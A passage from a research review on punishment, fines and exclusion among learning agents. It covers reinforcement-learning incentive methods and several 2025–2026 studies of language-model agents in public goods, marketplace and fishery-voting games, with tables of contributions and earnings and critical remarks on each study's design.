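Tang and colleagues object that rewarding agents for punishing is unrealistic and may lead them to neglect the game. In their tests, agents using Schmid and colleagues' method did worse than ordinary independent learners in Snowdrift, the Stag Hunt and Foraging. This result fits the incentives in the penalty game, where an agent can earn more by guessing its partners' actions correctly than by contributing.

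Schmid and colleagues argue that their payments solve both dilemmas at once, because fines make defection less attractive and the transfer gives agents a reason to impose them. Tang and colleagues describe the payments as pseudo-rewards, but the points come from the target, so no outside reward enters the game. Vinitsky and colleagues say the training bonus represents an internal drive, like people's motivation to disapprove of what their group disapproves of.

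The realism objection also applies to Tang and colleagues' own method. Its punishers receive no payment, but they can't refuse to punish. Self-interested agents outside a simulation would need a reason to adopt the rule and to keep following it when others left the fining to them.

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) addresses the delayed benefit more directly. An agent learns how much reward to give others for their actions by calculating how each reward would change their policies and how those changes would affect its own reward. This includes the benefit an ordinary learner misses, but it requires a model of how the other agents learn. The simplest version requires perfect knowledge of their parameters and learning updates, while a more general version has to estimate them.

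In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) use an outside planner that rewards and punishes players after predicting how they will learn from it. In some simple games, the players kept cooperating after the researchers switched the planner off. In others, cooperation required continued intervention, though the necessary rewards and punishments shrank over time. Because the planner did the punishing, no player could leave that job to another player.

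## Language-model agents offered sanctions

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, usually with further training to follow instructions. Researchers turn one into a player by describing a game in its prompt, asking for a move, and adding the results to the next prompt. The network's weights, the numerical values learned in training, do not change during the game. If an agent contributes less in round 5 than in round 1, it is because its prompt contains more history or its answers are partly random.

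In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built a commons game where agents can give up some of their own earnings to punish one another, and ran it with two kinds of agent. Simple rule-based agents copy the strategies of others who earn more. Language-model agents instead read a short description of how some of the others have done and then choose what to do.

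These experiments can show how trained models behave when sanctions are available, but not whether reward would teach an agent to punish. Unlike a Q-learner, a language model can respond to the threat of a fine before anyone is fined, and its training data probably includes descriptions of the classic experiments. Gupta and colleagues warn that in familiar games, models may be reproducing behaviour from their training data instead of reasoning about the game.

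The results are also specific to the model versions tested. Most of the models below date from 2024 and 2025, and none is among the strongest available in October 2026.

### Choosing whether to allow sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted a human experiment in which players choose between a group that allows sanctions and one that doesn't. Seven agents play for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chooses a group and decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplies each group's contributions by 1.6 and splits the total equally among its members. Members of the sanctioning group can then spend up to 20 more tokens on punishing or rewarding one another, and they keep what they don't spend. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target, and each token spent on a reward gives the target 1.

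If all seven agents join the sanctioning group, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens earns about 15.4 more than it would by contributing them. The others can cancel this gain by spending a little over 5 tokens in total on punishment, whereas making up the difference by rewarding a contributor takes all 15.4. But each token spent on punishment lowers the group's total by 4, while rewards only move tokens between agents.

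The ratio of punishment to reward was 1.66 among the people in the original experiment and between 0 and 0.88 among the models, so every model rewarded more than it punished.

The last column of the table shows what each model would have earned with the same contributions but no punishment, calculated from the rules of the game. An agent counts as free riding in a round if it contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

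| Model | Mean contribution | Free riding | Chose sanctioning group | Earned per round | Without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 41.4 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 | 47.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 | 46.6 |
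| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 | 45.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 | 43.2 |

The gap between the last two columns is presumably what the agents lost to punishment. GPT-4o agents hardly punished and lost almost nothing. Llama agents contributed the most but earned less than GPT-4o agents. The o3-mini agents at high effort did worst, averaging 37 tokens a round, when they would have earned 40 if nobody had contributed or sanctioned.

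The models in the bottom five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that such models free-ride more because they work out what benefits the individual and do it. They had GPT-4o sort the agents' stated reasons into categories. Agents whose cooperation collapsed, mainly o1-mini, were 32 percentage points more likely than steadily cooperative agents to cite the game-theoretic equilibrium, and 28 points more likely to say they meant to benefit from others' contributions. The cooperative agents were 63 points more likely to appeal to the good of the group.

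The o1-mini agents usually joined the group without sanctions, where a selfish player does best by contributing nothing. One agent gave this as its reason. That may not be the real cause of its choice, but it fits the incentives.

At low and medium effort, o3-mini hardly free-rode and contributed about half its tokens round after round, so the finding does not extend to reasoning models in general. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each because of the cost. All runs took place between January and March 2025.

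Some later evidence is consistent with this. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that instructing Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to reason step by step cut its cooperation by 99 percentage points.

A sanctioning group was always available, so the experiment can't show how much the sanctions raised contributions. The o3-mini agents at medium effort always joined that group but contributed only 11 tokens, so joining wasn't enough to produce full cooperation.

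### Contributions with and without fines

Two studies from 2026 compare the same game with and without fines. In both, agents play in groups of four for ten rounds. Each agent gets 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. In the version with fines, an agent can spend up to 10 tokens on fining each of the others, and each token spent takes 3 from the target. These rules are close to those that raised contributions among people.

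Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. Level-k theory classifies players by how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on. Teo argues that a language model's level depends on the type of game and stays the same from round to round, and that the model doesn't update its predictions about the other players.

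Fines raised people's average contribution in the final round from 3.0 tokens to 15.2, but produced no gain in language models of any size tested. Teo also tested the same fine under four names at four of the model sizes. The main comparison appears to have used the word "deduction". The table gives average contributions in the final round, with model sizes in billions of parameters (weights).

| Size | No fines | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
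|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | | | |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | | | |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

No name was consistently best or worst, and the harshest word, "punishment", gave the highest contributions at three of the four model sizes. Teo concludes that the economic cost of the fines lowers contributions, not the connotations of the word, but this seems too strong. In the 14-billion model, changing the name changed contributions by nearly 5 tokens, while introducing fines under the name "deduction" lowered them by about 2. In the 7-billion model, contributions were slightly higher with a "fee" than with no fines at all. Fines did not produce the large gain seen in humans under any name, but the size of the loss depended heavily on wording.

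The agents often fined the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more fines. The largest model tended to fine low contributors instead. People who fine high contributors are often taking revenge for earlier fines, but the models showed almost no sign of this. The correlation between the fines an agent received in one round and those it imposed in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12.

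Teo cautions that the pattern of targets changed with model size and wording, so it needs replication. Teo also notes that the software recorded a fine of zero when it could not read an agent's reply, so the true level of fining may be higher. Teo thinks these false zeros hardly affect the results on targets and retaliation. But if they are scattered through the data, they would tend to pull a correlation towards zero, which makes the finding of no retaliation less certain.

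The prompts may be a more serious problem. The examples printed in the paper list past contributions and earnings but not fines, and the printed requests for a contribution don't mention that fines may follow. If the agents saw only this, they had no threat to respond to in the first round and later had to infer fines from a drop in earnings. They also didn't know who had fined them.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) also suggests that such details matter. The researchers assigned strategies to agents, including some strategies that involve punishment. Defectors took over by the second iteration when the instructions gave no values for punishment. With explicit values and higher punishment costs, the agents moved to cooperative strategies. Because the researchers assigned the strategies, this isn't evidence that a model would choose to punish.

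Bin Tareaf tested a wider range of small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Fines lowered final contributions in four of the nine models where a comparison was possible, in one case by 53 per cent of the endowment, or more than 10 tokens. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never fined anyone, and their contributions did not change.

Models that spent more on fines tended to have larger falls in contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across eleven models. Fines may have driven contributions down, or agents may have fined more because others were contributing less.

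Most of the models paid for fines. Agents bought some in a median of 97 per cent of runs and spent a median of 2.5 tokens each per round. Each token spent destroys 4, so this spending lowers an agent's average income by 10 tokens a round. Moving from no contributions to full contributions raises it by only 12. Even if fines at that rate turned complete defectors into complete cooperators, the average agent would gain only 2 tokens a round.

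Fines also had less to correct than in human groups, where contributions decline without them. Seven of the eleven models in Bin Tareaf's tests ended the game contributing more than at the start, and two, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, finished at 97 per cent or above. Fines can't raise contributions much in such cases, though they can still do harm.

### Cooperation that lowers earnings

Fines can also leave agents poorer even when contributions rise. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) played ten rounds of nearly the same game. When each agent could send one word before acting, contributions rose from 48 to 71 per cent, but earnings fell from 184 to 128 tokens. Extra contributions always raise the group's total under these rules, so the lost tokens must have gone on fines. If no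 agent had contributed or fined, each would have finished with 200 tokens.

Madmoun and Lahlou repeated this with a multiplier of 4 instead of 1.6. Contributions reached 100 per cent, and earnings rose from 458 to 480 tokens. The 480 figure is puzzling because ten rounds of full contribution without fines would earn each agent 800 tokens.

In the main experiment, agents followed a curriculum, playing simpler games before the one with fines. After each game, another model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote a lesson from the results, which the researchers added to the agents' next prompts.

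| Preparation | Average earnings in the game with fines |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| A short public goods game | 199.0 |
| Three earlier games, in random order | 182.0 |
| Three earlier games, from simple to complex | 153.6 |
| The same three games, with bland lessons | 251.1 |

Agents earned 27 per cent less after the full curriculum than with no preparation. The lessons seem to have caused this, since agents did best when the same games came with advice such as "Consider your options carefully" instead. The early games were short Prisoner's Dilemmas in which defection earns more, and the lessons included this point. In 62 per cent of the reasoning the researchers examined, agents carried this pessimism into the longer game, where cooperation could have worked.

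Some agents also applied lessons about punishment mechanically. One fined a player for contributing 10 tokens when others had contributed 12 to 15, and cited an earlier lesson about the need for immediate punishment.

The "learning" here consisted entirely of text in a prompt. The results show how easily a few sentences can change the way a model uses fines. The study didn't run the final game without fines, so it can't show whether the agents would have done better without them. But after the full curriculum they finished with an average of 154 tokens, while the lowest possible average without any fining was 200.

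### Giving one agent the power to fine

When every agent can fine, each can leave the fining to others. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave the power to fine to a single manager in a group of five. The manager sees every contribution and can spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings a round on fines and another 10 on rewards. Each token spent on fines takes 3 tokens from a worker. Free riding gains a worker up to 13.6 tokens a round, so the manager can deter about two free riders at once.

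In the headline results, Grok 3 agents contributed something in 16 per cent of cases without a manager and in 100 per cent with one. For Qwen Plus, the figure rose from zero to between 56 and 76 per cent, depending on how the group chose its manager.

But unlike the comparison groups, the groups with managers could also talk. Talking alone raised Grok 3's cooperation from 4.5 to 95 per cent, and Qwen Plus reached 62 per cent. Results also varied between runs of nominally the same condition. Without a manager or communication, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96 per cent of the time in one experiment and 55.5 per cent in another.

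A fairer test used groups of five different models that could all talk, with and without an elected manager. Every group with a manager reached 99 or 100 per cent cooperation. Without a manager, cooperation was between 9 and 19.5 percentage points lower in each group that included Qwen Plus, and half a point lower in the group that didn't. The manager seems to have made Qwen Plus a more reliable contributor, though rewards may explain part of the effect. The test counted any contribution above zero as cooperation.

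### Fines and exclusion in one marketplace

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) comes closest to comparing fines with exclusion among language-model agents. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produce one of three goods and have to trade for the other two. An agent that accepts a trade can cheat by taking the goods without handing over its own. The agents are instructed to maximise their own score and told that they have no obligation to cooperate.

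The simulation lasts 200 rounds. After round 50, the researchers add agents programmed to cheat every time, until there are 16 of them. The table gives an honest agent's average score under different rules. Agents can send messages in every version.

| Rule | Rounds 1–50, no programmed cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A mediator carries out trades for agents that choose to use it | 359 | 1,556 |
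| Agents can cut trading links and see reputation scores | 339 | 1,352 |
| A regulator warns, fines and then suspends offenders | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Agents can sign contracts with penalties | 271 | 1,130 |
| Agents see reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Victims can file complaints, and offenders pay | 206 | 852 |
| Agents can fine one another | 189 | 685 |

In the final condition, an agent could anonymously spend 1 point to fine another agent 3 points, and the fine was announced to everyone. Honest agents ended up with 43 per cent less than they earned with messages alone.

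When agents could fine one another, the market did much worse than it did with messages alone, even in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed cheats arrived. Ng and Shen blame the second-order free-rider problem, saying that agents left the fining to others. This doesn't explain the result well, because if nobody fined anyone, the market should have performed about as well as it did with messages alone. Either agents fined one another a lot or the option to fine disrupted trade. An average of about 0.65 points spent on fines per agent per round would account for the whole gap in the first 50 rounds.

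Agents did much better when they could cut links. Cutting a link is a mild form of exclusion, since the target can no longer trade with that agent but can still trade with others. The agent that cuts the link loses only a possible trading partner, and the target can't cheat it again. This protection is a private benefit, much like the one an agent gets by removing a rival from an orchard.

This rule also gave agents reputation scores. Scores alone did worse than messages alone, which suggests that the ability to cut links accounted for the rule's effect. Ng and Shen based the rule on an earlier system, RepuNet. They say that cooperation in RepuNet's public goods games rose from 19 to 85 per cent when agents could cut ties with defectors.

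The regulator fined repeat offenders 2, 4 and then 6 points before suspending them from production and trade for three rounds. No agent had to give up points to enforce the rules. Honest agents earned 7 per cent more than with messages alone, and their earnings held up as cheats joined the market. Because the regulator used fines and suspensions together, it is unclear which of them helped.

Ng and Shen ran each version once, with a single model, so small differences in the ranking may be chance. Fines and cutting links differ by a factor of nearly two, but a second run could still change that gap.

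### Voting to exile a member

In Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, agents can permanently remove one another only by passing a law. Five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each needs 7 fish a round and drops out permanently if it can't cover a shortfall from savings. The agents write laws as short computer programs, which can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings around or exile an agent. A checker reports what a proposed law would do if it passed immediately, and the agents then vote.

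Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen 3.5 122B and Mistral Large 3. These are the newest models in any experiment here.

The agents often proposed exile but rarely approved it. Laws whose preview named the agent to be removed made up 17 per cent of all proposals. Catch limits made up 47 per cent and welfare measures about 30 per cent. Only 1.6 per cent of the exile laws passed, compared with 35 per cent of catch limits. In the human experiments on expulsion, groups of sixteen voted somebody out in nearly every game.

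The form of the proposal strongly affected how agents voted. Rehm took one law from an earlier run and asked agents to vote on different versions of it. When the preview showed a named agent being removed immediately, 8 per cent of votes were in favour, compared with 55 per cent when the law would remove someone only in a future crisis. Showing voters the full program did not eliminate the difference, even though most of them described the removal correctly in their own words.

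Agents from seven of the eight models were also less willing to vote for their own proposal if it turned out to exile them. Qwen 3.5 122B agents supported their own exile laws 85 per cent of the time when the preview showed that someone else would be exiled, and 3 per cent of the time when it showed that they would be.

Exile in this game mostly serves to reduce the number of agents that need fish. In the harshest version, the lake can eventually supply only 28 fish a round, exactly enough for four agents, so five would run short even if they all showed restraint. Removing one helps by incapacitation, because that agent can no longer fish, whether or not it has ever overfished. The game is a weak test of whether the threat of exile makes agents fish less.

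In that version, ordinary groups got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 2.5 per cent of runs. When the models could reason at length before proposing and voting, they proposed and passed more exile laws, and the share rose to 27.5 per cent. All eleven groups that succeeded with longer reasoning had removed someone. In some of the public goods games, by contrast, longer reasoning went with more free riding.

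A shared reserve of 100 units raised survival by the same amount with almost no exile. Ten of the eleven groups that succeeded with the reserve kept all five members by passing laws to share it out.

Passing more exile laws was not enough to make groups succeed. When a single agent could enact laws without a vote, every exile law passed, but only 15 per cent of groups succeeded. Timing may explain part of this. All seven groups that first removed someone in the opening rounds succeeded, compared with one of six that waited until round 6 or later. Rehm treats this as suggestive, since groups that passed laws early may already have been doing better.

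These exile votes are hard to compare with fines. A single agent can impose a fine, which takes a few tokens from a target that keeps playing, whereas exile needs a majority and ends the target's game. This may be why many models fined others freely in one game while agents in the other voted down removals that could have saved the group. Cutting a trading link is closer to a fine, since one agent can do it alone and the target stays in play. It is the only form of exclusion here that agents could use without a vote or a regulator.
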